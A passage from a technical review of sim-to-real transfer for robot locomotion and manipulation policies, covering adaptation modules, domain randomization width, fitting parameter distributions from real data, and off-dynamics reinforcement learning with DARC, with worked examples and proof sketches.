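Lee and colleagues then varied the length of the student's memory in simulation. It made little difference on even slopes. But students with two seconds of memory climbed higher steps than students with a single reading, and they strayed 35.5% less from their course under a sideways push of 50 newtons. The short-memory students failed most often when the hind legs reached the step, whereas a student that still has the readings from when its front foot struck the edge can lift its hind feet higher.

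On hardware, the same controller drove two generations of ANYmal through mud, snow and undergrowth. It also completed four one-hour missions in a robotics competition without a failure.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used many teachers instead of one. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a specialist policy for each, and then trained one recurrent student to imitate them all. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and training the student took another two. The student has only 2,084 weights, few enough to run on a tiny drone's microcontroller, and it flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg.

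Eschmann and colleagues point out that a policy without memory would have to fly every aircraft as cautiously as the least agile one requires. With memory, the student policy can work out which kind of aircraft it is flying. It does not need to estimate mass and thrust separately, because ratios such as thrust to weight are enough to choose the motor commands.

### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, separate the inference from the control. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation, and its principle is the one in the joint example: the difference between the commanded and the actual movement depends on the dynamics. They trained it entirely in simulation for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, in two phases:

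1. An encoder compresses 17 facts about the simulated environment, including payload, motor strength and friction, into eight numbers called the extrinsics. A base policy receives these along with the current state and the previous action, and outputs target angles for the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together, over 1.2 billion simulated steps.
2. An adaptation module learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator knows the correct answer, so this is ordinary supervised learning, and it takes only 80 million steps. The base policy acts on the module's own predictions while the data accumulate, so the module also sees the consequences of its mistakes.

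On the robot, the module replaces the encoder. It updates its estimate ten times a second, while the base policy uses the latest estimate to choose an action a hundred times a second. This split lets the system run on the robot's modest computer.

The eight numbers do not have to be physically correct. A leg may respond weakly because the motor is weak or because the load is heavy, and half a second of walking may not distinguish the two. If both call for the same action, the policy does not need to know. In simulated tests with parameter ranges slightly wider than in training, and with parameters that could change in mid-episode, this indirect estimate worked better than a direct one:

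| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization without adaptation | 62.4% |
| Policy that estimates the 17 physical values directly | 56.5% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy that receives the true extrinsics | 76.2% |

RMA closed most of the performance gap between a policy given no information about the environment and one given all the relevant information. A policy given a direct estimate did worse than one given no estimate, presumably because it acted on errors in the estimate.

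Direct estimation can still work for a few quantities with large effects. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimate the mass of the trunk and the limits of each joint. In simulation, the estimates settled within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change. A real Unitree Go2, a 15.7 kg four-legged robot, kept walking with one leg fully locked and with a 5 kg payload, while policies without adaptation failed. The estimates were most accurate with a history of about 50 time steps, and longer histories helped little or made them worse.

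### Adaptation in context

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can take the recent history as input and weigh each part of it when choosing the next action. Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to Digit, the humanoid that walked outdoors. The network's input is the last 16 pairs of observations and actions, which cover about a third of a second.

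Training again begins with a privileged teacher. The student maximizes reward while imitating the teacher, but the weight on imitation falls to zero about halfway through so that the student can eventually surpass the teacher. Using either objective alone gave worse results.

Digit did not fall once in a week of full-day outdoor tests. It had no cameras and had not trained on steps, but after catching a foot on one, it lifted its legs higher and faster on the next attempts. It also shortened its stride down a slope and returned to its normal gait on flat ground. A very strong pull on a cable could still make it fall. In simulated comparisons, the transformer did better than a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a network without memory.

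A third of a second of memory is enough to detect a slippery floor, but perhaps not to work out how to walk with a missing limb. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the policy's memory to as much as 18 seconds and kept it when the robot fell and started again. They trained the policy on about 100,000 randomly generated legged and wheeled robots to maximize total reward over several attempts, so it loses little reward by falling in the first attempt if that improves the later ones.

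A real Go2 with a locked knee tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked after two to three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, the robot at first stepped in place, then began moving forward with large swings of its thighs. In the most unstable test, a two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third, with the policy's network weights unchanged throughout.

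In simulation, LocoFormer scored 0.96 out of 1 on ten robots not seen in training, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot. A recurrent network trained in the same way scored 0.37. Recurrent networks can still work in other settings, since a tiny one was enough for the ten quadrotors. But the quadrotors' bodies varied much less than those of the robots here, and Eschmann and colleagues trained their network by imitation. LocoFormer needed 500 times the computation of a policy for a single robot.

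### When the real dynamics lie outside the family

The formula for the joint's second command is exact for any k, but a trained network only approximates it, and only for movements that occurred in training. If k ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, the movements ranged from 0.4 to 1.2. A joint with k = 3 moves 2.4, and the correct second command is −0.47. A network that continued the curve in a straight line beyond 1.2 would command −0.8 and send the joint back to where it started.

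An effect that was absent from training can mislead even a policy that uses the exact formula. Suppose that k is 1 but the motor responds one step late, as in the cheaper Open Ant. The joint does not move after the first command. Training varied only the joint's strength, so the policy may treat this as the weakest joint in the family, with k = 0.5, and send a command of 2. Together the two commands move the joint by 2.8, nearly three times the intended distance.

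Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the conditions the robot will meet. In experiments, however, policies also handled some conditions outside their training range. Their A1 robot carried 12 kg, equal to its body weight, with a high success rate, although training included loads only up to 6 kg. Without the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but did not move forward either. Lee and colleagues simulated only rigid ground and no payloads, yet their ANYmal robot crossed mud and moss, and climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with an extra 10 kg on its back. This likely worked because these conditions resemble others that training did include. For a robot without cameras, soft ground may produce much the same sensor readings as uneven or slippery ground.

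This tolerance has limits. In *FADA* (2026), a simulated humanoid trained with loads from −3 to 6 kg completed only 43% of its commanded steps before failing when it carried 20 kg. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), real humanoids with randomized policies coped with an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but they fell on a 6 cm thick gym mat with the policies from every training run. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026), RMA failed when a joint stopped responding mid-episode, a structural change that its training had not covered.

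LocoFormer coped with locked joints that were also absent from its training, which suggests that a much broader training family and a longer memory can help a policy adjust to dynamics outside that family. The two experiments used different robots and methods, so they do not show whether the broader family or the longer memory mattered more. The Go2's 5 kg payload was well inside the training range of −3 to +7 kg, so that test demonstrates only fast inference within the family.

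*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) traces the weakness to the training objective. The network learns correlations between histories and privileged facts but never has to predict what the robot will do next, so it cannot detect when its estimate is wrong. This is a fair criticism of RMA, whose module always outputs eight numbers, even when no simulator setting fits the observed history. *TAM* (2026) adds that the estimate is useful only to the policy trained with it, so each new policy needs its own adaptation training.

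Adaptation can be dangerous even when the policy's weights are fixed. The two-legged robot without ankles had to fall on real hardware before it could walk. Memory also makes a policy harder to check, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists this as a drawback of adaptation. A robot in a given posture may act differently depending on what happened in the preceding seconds, so a tester has to consider possible histories as well as possible states.

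## How wide should the randomization be, and can real data set it?

For the joint that moves by k·u, a wider range of k leads to a more cautious command, but a narrower range may exclude the real joint's k. A developer who knew the real k would not need a range. The width of the range should therefore depend on how uncertain the developer is about the real system, and measurements from that system should allow a narrower range.

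### When wider ranges stop helping

A wide range can make a task too hard to learn even if the policy can observe what has changed. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated Franka arm to open a cabinet drawer while varying the cabinet's sideways position. The policy's input included the position of the drawer handle. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer. As the team raised the deviation to 10 cm, policies still reached the handle but no longer opened the drawer. Each policy had only 200 rounds of training, so longer training might have helped.

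More training can't help when a task has no solution. In a second task, a robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. A wide randomization range produced many simulators in which the peg was too large for the hole or the rope was too short.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared ranges of different widths on 18 simulated control tasks. They used three learning algorithms. PPO learns only from the current policy's experience, SAC also reuses stored experience from earlier policies, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. Each algorithm trained once without randomization and once with each of four ranges, which multiply the default values by random factors:

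| Parameter | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.8 |
| Joint damping | 0.7–1.5 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.5–2.0 | 0.3–3.0 |
| Motor strength | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.6 |
| Friction | 0.7–1.3 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–2.0 |
| Link length | 0.95–1.05 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 |

The team then tested the policies on two fixed sets of 15 simulators. In the first set, every parameter lay within the narrow range. In the second, the shifted set, every parameter lay outside the narrow range but inside the broad one.

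On the first set, narrow randomization often did better than none, and widening the range further could reduce the gain. On the shifted set, only the broad and extensive ranges fully covered the test conditions, but they did not consistently do better than the narrow and moderate ones. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, all three algorithms did well on the shifted set after training on the narrow range, which included none of that set's simulators. No algorithm consistently gained more from randomization than the others.

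One likely reason is that a policy trained on a wide range gets little practice on the simulators most like the default. If the five factors are drawn independently, only about 6% of simulators from the extensive range have all five inside the broad range, and about 1 in 600 have all five inside the narrow range.

These results are a reason not to widen ranges as a precaution, but the best width varied with the task and the algorithm. All the tests used the same physics engine as the training, and Hamed and colleagues tested only the best of several training runs, so their results don't show how often training failed.

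### Varying a few parameters at a time

A developer can also introduce randomizations one at a time. In *Continual Domain Randomization*, Josifovski, Auddy and colleagues (2024) first trained a policy without randomization, then continued training it in three stages. Each stage randomized only one effect: sensor noise, delay or the motors' response.

A network trained in stages tends to forget the earlier ones. To limit this, the team added a penalty to the training loss L(θ) of each new stage:

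L(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)².

Here θⱼ* is the value of weight j at the end of the previous stage, and Fⱼ measures how strongly that weight affects the policy's choice of action. The penalty discourages changes to important weights and lets the others adapt. One version stores a separate set of θ* and F for every earlier stage. A lighter version stores only the latest weights and a running total of F.

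The values below are average rewards over ten training runs on a task where a KUKA arm had to reach a target and stay there. Values closer to zero are better, and paired values are for two different orders of the stages.

| Training | Simulator without randomization | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | −119 | −208 |
| One effect at a time, no penalty | −120, −122 | −198, −197 |
| One effect at a time, lighter version of the penalty | −129, −131 | −144, −147 |
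| All three effects at once | −129 | −147 |

Training in stages without the penalty was hardly better on the real arm than no randomization. Adding the penalty made it as good as ordinary randomization, but not clearly better.

Results for a harder task, grasping a cube, were mixed. The lighter version succeeded in 60% of real attempts with one order of stages and 20% with the other, compared with 40% for full randomization. Policies trained without randomization also succeeded in 60% of attempts, but they moved jerkily. Each figure comes from only five trained policies, so the differences may be due to chance.

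The ranges caused part of the difficulty. Josifovski and colleagues note that 10% sensor noise made the cube's position uncertain by up to 200 mm in either direction, four times the cube's width. Training on one parameter at a time does not correct a range that is too wide. Nor does automatic domain randomization, which widens ranges according to what the policy can handle in simulation. Neither method uses real data, so the developer cannot use either to find the real robot's values.

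### Tuning the distribution with new trials

System identification finds the single set of simulator parameter values that best reproduces real data. Several newer methods instead fit a distribution over those parameters and use it for domain randomization when training a policy.

SimOpt, the method of Chebotar and colleagues, adjusts the distribution in rounds. In each round, it trains a policy on the current distribution, then runs it a few times on the real robot and in thousands of simulators drawn from that distribution. It then shifts the distribution towards the parameters whose simulated trajectories are closest to the real ones. It limits the size of each shift to keep the new distribution close to the simulators in which the current policy has trained.

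On the real peg task, the robot at first missed the hole. After two rounds of three real runs each, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. For the real drawer, one round of three runs was enough. The first policy had pushed so hard on the handle with one finger that the gripper came open, but the next policy opened the drawer in all 20 trials. These are large gains from few runs, although the team did not test a carefully hand-tuned distribution on the same hardware.

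SimOpt doesn't need to measure rewards on the real robot, and it can work with partial observations. For the peg task, it used the arm's joint angles and the peg's position but not the rope's shape. It can also learn correlations between simulation parameters, which are lost when each parameter is sampled independently. In the fitted distribution, the compliance and damping of the arm's joints became correlated, because an error in one can partly cancel an error in the other.

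Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, judge a distribution only by the real return of the policy it produces. Their method, BayRn, solves two nested problems, where φ stands for the settings of the distribution, such as the mean and variance of each mass:

- Inner problem: θ*(φ) = the policy with the highest average return over simulators drawn from p_φ(ξ).
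- Outer problem: φ* = the settings for which θ*(φ) has the highest return on the real robot.

Testing one value of φ takes a full training run and several real trials, so BayRn uses the returns measured so far to choose which value to test next. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to those returns. The model predicts the return for each untested value and the uncertainty of that prediction, and BayRn then tests the value with the largest expected improvement. The model needs results from about 5 to 10 initial values before its predictions are useful.

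BayRn adjusts the simulator's parameter distribution to raise the policy's return on the real system, not to make the simulator realistic. Suppose that the real joint has k = 1.25. Training on k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 with equal chance produces the command 0.8, which moves this joint by exactly 1. BayRn could not improve on that distribution, although neither simulated joint matches the real one. SimOpt would move the distribution towards 1.25. BayRn's approach can be an advantage when no parameter values reproduce the real system, but it uses only one number, the return, from each trial. Both methods need new real trials in every round, with policies that may not yet work.

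### Fitting the distribution to existing logs

Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, avoid those trials. Their method needs only recorded states and actions, which can come from any safe policy, even one for another task, or from a person who guides the robot by hand. It fits a mean and a variance for each parameter as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess of the means and variances.
2. Draw K sets of parameters from the current distribution.
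3. For each recorded transition and each parameter set, put the simulator into the recorded state, apply the recorded action or short series of actions, and note the resulting state.
4. Calculate the mean m and covariance C of the K resulting states, and add a small constant ε to each variance in C to allow for sensor noise.
5. Score the real next state s′ by its log-likelihood under a normal distribution with this mean and covariance, which, apart from a constant, is −½ [log det C + (m − s′)ᵀ C⁻¹ (m − s′)].
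6. Add up the scores of all transitions, adjust the means and variances to raise the total, and return to step 2 until the total stops improving.
7. Train a policy with the final distribution and deploy it unchanged.

The score penalises a narrow distribution heavily when its predictions miss the real state, and a wide one for the size of its covariance. The fit therefore favours a distribution about as wide as the prediction errors.

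Suppose the log contains two commands of u = 1, which moved the joint 0.9 and 1.1. If k has mean μ and variance v, the predicted movement has mean μ and variance v + ε. The likelihood is highest when μ = 1 and v + ε = 0.01. The fitted standard deviation of k is therefore 0.1 if ε = 0 and 0.06 if ε = 0.0064. If ε is 0.01 or more, it is zero, and the method becomes ordinary system identification.

The developer therefore still affects the width of the distribution by choosing ε. If ε is too small, DROPO treats sensor noise and physics missing from the simulator as variation in the parameters, and the distribution becomes too wide. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the average error between simulated and real trajectories no longer falls noticeably.

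The log also has to contain the relevant evidence. It can't be used to estimate an object's friction if the object never moves in the recording. Because DROPO sets the simulator to each recorded state, the log also has to contain the full state. This rules out tasks such as the peg on a rope, where Chebotar and colleagues could not continuously measure how the rope was bent.

### A comparison on ten seconds of data

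Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022), in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, compared these three methods with DROID, an earlier method that also uses recorded data:

| Method | What it fits | Real data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SimOpt | Trajectories of the current policy | New trials in every round |
| BayRn | Return of the current policy | New trials in every round, with rewards |
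| DROID | Whole recorded trajectories | Logs only |
| DROPO | Separate recorded transitions | Logs only, with the full state |

A second simulator replaced the real robot. The four tasks used a one-legged hopper with 4 unknown parameters, a running robot with 8, a two-legged walker with 13 and a humanoid with 30. SimOpt and BayRn ran for five rounds. SimOpt collected at most 200 transitions per round, or about ten seconds of movement over all five rounds, and DROID and DROPO received the same recordings. BayRn also started with the results of ten policies trained on random ranges. Each task had a basic version, a version with sensor noise and a version in which some parameters were fixed at values 20% too low.

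In the basic version, SimOpt solved every task within five rounds, and DROPO did so with a single trajectory. DROPO also coped with sensor noise on all four tasks and had the best overall results when some parameters were wrong. BayRn did worse on tasks with many parameters, because Gaussian processes scale poorly with the number of parameters, and Tiboni and colleagues did not run it on the humanoid. But BayRn beat every other method on the hopper with wrong parameters, which they attribute to its direct search for a high return.

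SimOpt's weakness is that each policy collects the data for the next round. If the robot soon falls over, or an arm never touches its object, the trajectories contain little information about the relevant parameters. The next distribution is then poor, and so is the policy trained on it. On the humanoid, this sometimes happened with sensor noise or wrong parameters. A variant in which the initial policy collected all the data failed on the walker, while ordinary SimOpt succeeded, which suggests that better policies collect better data.

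DROID failed for a different reason. It uses open-loop replay, which starts the simulator in the first recorded state and runs all the recorded commands in order without adjusting them to what happens. A small error in the parameters changes the posture slightly, later commands no longer suit it, and the simulated walker may fall where the real one kept walking. After the fall, the distance between the two trajectories is little help in identifying which parameters were wrong. Adding more recordings made DROID worse on the walker in the basic version. DROPO replays the same commands but returns the simulator to the recorded state at every transition, so errors do not accumulate.

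DROID's fitted distributions also shrank to almost zero width, so little randomization remained. DROPO got better results, but it needed several runs to choose ε and much more computation. The benchmark also gave DROPO complete states, which are easy to record in a simulator but often not on a robot, so its advantage may be smaller on hardware.

### What enough data would guarantee

Fickinger and colleagues analyse this kind of offline fitting mathematically. For a log of N transitions, they choose the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution over parameters that maximize

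(1/N) Σᵢ log q(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ), where q(s′ | s, a) = E[p_ξ(s′ | s, a)] and ξ is drawn from that distribution.

This is maximum-likelihood estimation, where q is the average probability that the randomized simulators assign to a real transition. The estimate is provably consistent, meaning that as N grows, μ converges to the parameters of the real system and Σ converges to zero.

The proof has two main steps. First, with enough data, the average log-likelihood in the log approaches its expected value for all candidate distributions at once. Second, this expected value is highest for distributions that reproduce the real dynamics exactly, and by assumption only one does. The assumptions are:

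- The real system is one of the simulators in the family.
- Transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the parameters, and the search covers a bounded set of distributions.
- Every candidate distribution gives every recorded transition at least some fixed positive probability density.
- The log covers states and actions that reveal the parameters, so that no other distribution fits equally well.
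- The recorded transitions are independent of one another.

Under these assumptions, large errors become less likely as the log grows. If the log-likelihood also changes at a bounded rate as μ and Σ change, the estimate converges to the true values with probability one.

Some of these conditions are stronger than the basic result requires. A log from one fixed policy can suffice, even though its transitions depend on one another, if its statistics stay constant over time and a long recording is representative. Requiring a positive minimum density excludes models with normally distributed noise, whose density approaches zero far from the mean, but a weaker condition on rare transitions is enough.

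The first and fourth assumptions matter more in practice. If a parameter can't be determined from the log, the estimate converges only to a set of distributions that fit the log equally well. One of these may be narrowly concentrated around the wrong friction value, for example, and a policy trained on it would not have been trained for the real value. If the real system is not in the family, the estimate approaches the distribution with the highest average log-likelihood, and its width need not shrink to zero.

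The guarantee improves the earlier bounds on the sim-to-real gap. Chen and colleagues' bound for a continuous family of simulators divides by ν, the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. In the example with five parameters, ν was one in 100,000. Fickinger and colleagues show that, with enough data, the fitted distribution puts more than half its probability within any chosen distance of the real parameters. The factor 1/ν then falls from 100,000 to less than 2.

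They also give a bound that holds when the simulator family does not contain the real system. For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their proof shows that

gap on the real system ≤ gap in the fitted model + 2H²Δ,

where Δ is the largest total variation distance between the real dynamics and q in any state and action. (The theorem itself is stated with a looser factor of 4.) With H = 100 and Δ = 0.0001, the extra loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. With Δ = 0.01, the bound is 200 and guarantees nothing. The fitted model in this theorem also effectively redraws the parameters at every step, while domain randomization usually keeps them for an episode. The two agree only once the fitted distribution has almost no width.

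None of these results gives the number of transitions needed to make the gap small, but they do clarify what the width is for. The right width would be zero if we had unlimited informative data, a correct family of simulators and a robot that never changed. In practice, randomization has to cover the uncertainty left by a short log of real data, as well as wear on the robot and physics missing from the simulator.

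### When no parameter value fits

If a simulator leaves out some of the physics, a perfectly predictable robot can look random. Suppose play in the real joint's gears absorbs the first 0.2 of every command, so a command u above 0.2 moves the joint by u − 0.2. A command of 0.3 then moves it 0.1, and a command of 1 moves it 0.8. No single k fits both movements, because the first implies k = 0.33 and the second implies k = 0.8.

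A normal distribution fitted to these two values has a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The best single command for that distribution is 1.51, which moves the real joint 1.31 instead of 1. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the simulator has no parameter for the play.

The remedy is to change the simulator's equations. The learned motor model for ANYmal, which He and Xu credit to Hwangbo and colleagues (2019), does this and leaves the rigid-body physics unchanged. Such a network learns from recordings how the motors respond to commands. For the joint, it could learn that nothing happens below 0.2 and that the movement grows in proportion above it. Training it requires suitable motor logs, but no trials of the policy that will eventually control the robot.

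ASAP (2025), the method that taught a Unitree G1 humanoid agile movements, keeps the simulator's formulas and corrects the commands that enter them. A network learns a correction Δ(s, a), and the simulator executes a + Δ(s, a) instead of a. For the joint, the right correction is −0.2 for any command above 0.2. With k = 1, the simulator then reproduces both recorded movements exactly, and a policy trained in it will learn to command 1.2, which moves the real joint by 1. The policy runs on the robot without the correction because the real gears already have this effect. ASAP learns the correction from runs on the real robot and then continues training the policy in the corrected simulator, so it needs real trials unless suitable recordings already exist.

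Other methods make the simulated scene more accurate instead of the simulated motors. RialTo, a 2024 system that He and Xu also describe, scans a real environment to build a simulated copy with moving parts, adds human demonstrations, trains a policy in that copy with reinforcement learning, and then transfers the policy to the robot. Across eight manipulation tasks, it was over 67 percentage points more robust than a policy trained only by imitation. That gain includes the benefit of reinforcement learning itself, so it does not measure how much the accurate scene contributed.

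He and Xu similarly note that developers across the field often combine simulator repairs with randomization, and that only matched experiments that remove one component at a time could separate their effects. Learned corrections also depend on the recordings used to train them. A network trained only on slow walking may predict the wrong torque for a jump, and a policy can then learn to exploit that error, as it can with errors in any other simulator. Some randomization around the repaired model therefore remains useful, though the range can be narrower than before the repair.

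## How does off-dynamics reinforcement learning use a small amount of real experience?

Methods that fit a randomization range or repair a motor model use real data to change the simulator. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning can instead leave the simulator as it is and use the data to change how the policy trains. DARC, the method that gave the field its name, reduces the reward for simulated transitions that would be unlikely in the target domain. The developer doesn't have to know which simulator parameter is wrong, or whether changing any parameter could correct the error.

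### Plentiful source data, scarce target data

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the source and target domains differ only in their dynamics, written p_source(s′ | s, a) and p_target(s′ | s, a). The developer can collect as much experience as needed in the source domain but only a little in the target domain, and wants the policy with the highest expected discounted return there.

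Besides simulators, *Maintaining the illusion of reality* (Eysenbach, 2020) mentions farms of robot arms and closed test sites for self-driving cars as source domains. A car that practises on a dry racetrack may learn to accelerate hard and cut corners, which could make it skid off an icy public road.

How much real experience counts as small depends on the amount of source data. In *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023) give the example of ten source transitions for every target transition. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* addresses the offline version of the problem, in which the policy learns from two fixed datasets, a source dataset and a much smaller target dataset. The developer then doesn't have to run an unfinished policy on the real system, but also can't collect transitions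 that turn out to be missing.

*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, source data do not reduce the number of target samples needed, even when the two domains have similar dynamics, unless there is further information, such as how much the dynamics differ. A method can therefore guarantee a reduction only under some assumption about how the domains are related.

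### From trajectories to a reward correction

DARC stands for domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers. Eysenbach and colleagues derive it by comparing two probability distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode:

1. Define the desired trajectories. Let p(τ) be proportional to p₁(s₁) · Π p_target(s′ | s, a) · exp(Σ r(s, a)), where p₁ is the distribution of starting states and the product and sum run over the steps of the episode. A trajectory is likely under p if the target dynamics could easily produce it and it earns a high reward. Each extra unit of reward makes it e times as likely, or about 2.7 times.
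2. Write down the trajectories that the policy π produces in the source domain: q(τ) = p₁(s₁) · Π p_source(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s).
3. Measure the difference between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p) = E[log q(τ) − log p(τ)], which is zero only if they are identical. The average is over trajectories drawn from q, so source episodes are enough to estimate it.
4. Insert the two definitions. The starting distribution cancels and the products become sums, so D(q‖p) = E[Σ (log π + log p_source − log p_target − r)] plus a constant that does not depend on the policy.
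5. Reverse the sign. Minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing

E[Σ (r + Δr + H)], where Δr = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a).

H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how randomly it chooses actions. Algorithms such as SAC already add an entropy term to the reward to encourage exploration, so the only new term is the correction Δr. Where the two dynamics match, Δr is zero and training is unchanged.

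Suppose a walking robot can cross a wet patch or go around it, and a crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 in the simulator but 0.1 in reality. Each successful crossing in the simulator then gets a correction of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A failed crossing has probability 0.1 in the simulator and 0.9 in reality, so its correction is +2.2. The simulator produces nine successes for every failure, so the average correction for trying to cross is 0.9 × (−2.2) + 0.1 × 2.2, or about −1.76.

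This average is minus the divergence between the two next-state distributions, so it is never positive. On average, DARC therefore lowers the reward for actions whose effects differ between the domains and never raises the reward for any action.

Suppose a successful crossing earns 2 and the detour earns 1 in both domains. Ordinary training in the simulator favors the crossing, which earns 1.8 on average there. With the correction, the crossing is worth only 0.04, so the policy mostly takes the detour, which is the right choice because a real crossing would earn only 0.2 on average.

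However, the correction does not grow with the reward. If both rewards are ten times as large, the crossing is worth 18 − 1.76 = 16.24 and the detour 10. The policy then crosses and earns 2 on average in reality instead of 10. The correction can be multiplied by a constant, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) did with factors of 1.5 and 2 on simulated robots in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*. In most cases this narrowed the gap between source and target returns, but it also lowered the target return, because the policy gave up reward to behave more similarly in both domains.

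### Why the correction needs two classifiers

The formula for Δr contains the target dynamics, which are unknown. Learning a full model of them would mean predicting every number in the next state, and there are 111 for the Ant robot in these experiments. DARC instead trains classifiers for the simpler task of predicting whether a transition came from the source or the target domain.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transition came from the target domain are

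p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′) = [p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a)] × [p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a)].

The first factor on the right is the ratio that DARC needs. Taking logarithms gives

Δr = log-odds of target given (s, a, s′) − log-odds of target given (s, a).

One classifier therefore takes the state, the action and the next state as input, while the other takes only the state and the action. The difference between their predictions shows what information the next state adds about the domain.

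Two classifiers are needed because an action may be more common in the simulated data than in the real data. Suppose that the training data contain 1,000 simulated attempts to cross the wet patch and 100 real ones. With the probabilities above, 900 of the simulated attempts and 10 of the real ones succeed. For a successful crossing, the first classifier gives log-odds of ln(10/900) = −4.5. For the attempt alone, without its outcome, the second gives ln(100/1,000) = −2.3. The difference is −2.2, the correct value. Using only the first classifier would roughly double the penalty, and would penalize the attempt by 2.3 even if the two dynamics were identical.

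Training on equal numbers of source and target transitions does not solve this, because the policy may still visit some states more often in one domain than in the other. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier in an experiment with a simulated arm, performance fell considerably.

The classifiers also need the action as an input. MATL, a method from 2017, changes the reward in a similar way, but its classifier does not receive the action. Eysenbach and colleagues compared DARC with MATL in a gridworld where the effects of "up" and "down" were swapped in one square of the target domain. The data came from a policy that moved at random, so each next state was equally common in both domains, and only the combination of action and next state revealed the difference. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials and MATL in none.

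With so few target transitions, a classifier can memorize them instead of learning the dynamics. The team added random noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent this. Too little or too much noise reduced performance.

### The training loop

DARC adds the classifiers to an existing learning algorithm, which in these experiments was SAC:

1. Train in the source domain without the correction for a warm-up period, usually 100,000 steps. This step is optional but made learning slightly more stable.
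2. Run the current policy in the source domain and store the transitions.
3. At regular intervals, run the current policy in the target domain and store those transitions separately. In most of the experiments this gave one target step for every ten source steps.
4. Draw a batch from each store and update both classifiers.
5. Add the estimated Δr to the reward of each source transition.
6. Update the critic and the policy with the corrected source transitions, then return to step 2.

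DARC uses the target transitions only to train its classifiers. It never uses a reward from the target domain, which helps when the real system has no sensor for measuring reward.

But step 3 runs the current policy in the target domain throughout training. Running an unfinished policy on a physical robot would be risky, and after a warm-up the policy may even have learned to rely on the simulator's errors. The correction cannot prevent the first mistakes, because the classifiers need target data before they can estimate the correction. Fresh target data also matter later in training, because a changed policy can reach states and actions that the earlier data did not cover.

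Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the reward correction, Δr, while a simulated arm learned a task in which one of its joints was broken in the target domain. They left Δr out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps, and it fell steadily as the policy learned to use that joint. Once they added it, Δr rose, reaching about zero after a million steps. The return in the target domain began to improve only after they added the correction.

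### What the guarantee assumes

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest corrected return satisfies

return in the target domain ≥ best possible return there − 4 · R_max · √(ε/2).

Both returns include the entropy term, and R_max is the largest such return of any trajectory. The proof has three steps:

1. Maximizing the corrected reward is equivalent to maximizing the ordinary reward in the source domain over a restricted set of policies. For each policy in this set, the divergence between source and target dynamics, added up over an episode, is at most some number ε.
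2. For every policy in the set, the returns in the two domains differ by at most 2 · R_max · √(ε/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance in terms of the divergence.
3. If the best policy for the target domain is in the set, DARC's policy does at least as well in the source domain. In the target domain, DARC's return may be lower by the amount in step 2 and the best policy's return may be higher by the same amount, which gives the factor of 4.

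With R_max = 100, the loss is at most 4 if ε = 0.0002 and at most 40 if ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.125 the bound reaches 100, which guarantees nothing if returns lie between 0 and 100. One attempt to cross the wet patch has a divergence of 1.76, so the bound is informative only for policies that almost never attempt it. The theorem also assumes the exact Δr, so it does not establish how many target transitions the classifiers need.

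The first assumption behind DARC is full support, meaning that every transition possible in the target domain is also possible in the source domain:

p_target(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies p_source(s′ | s, a) > 0.

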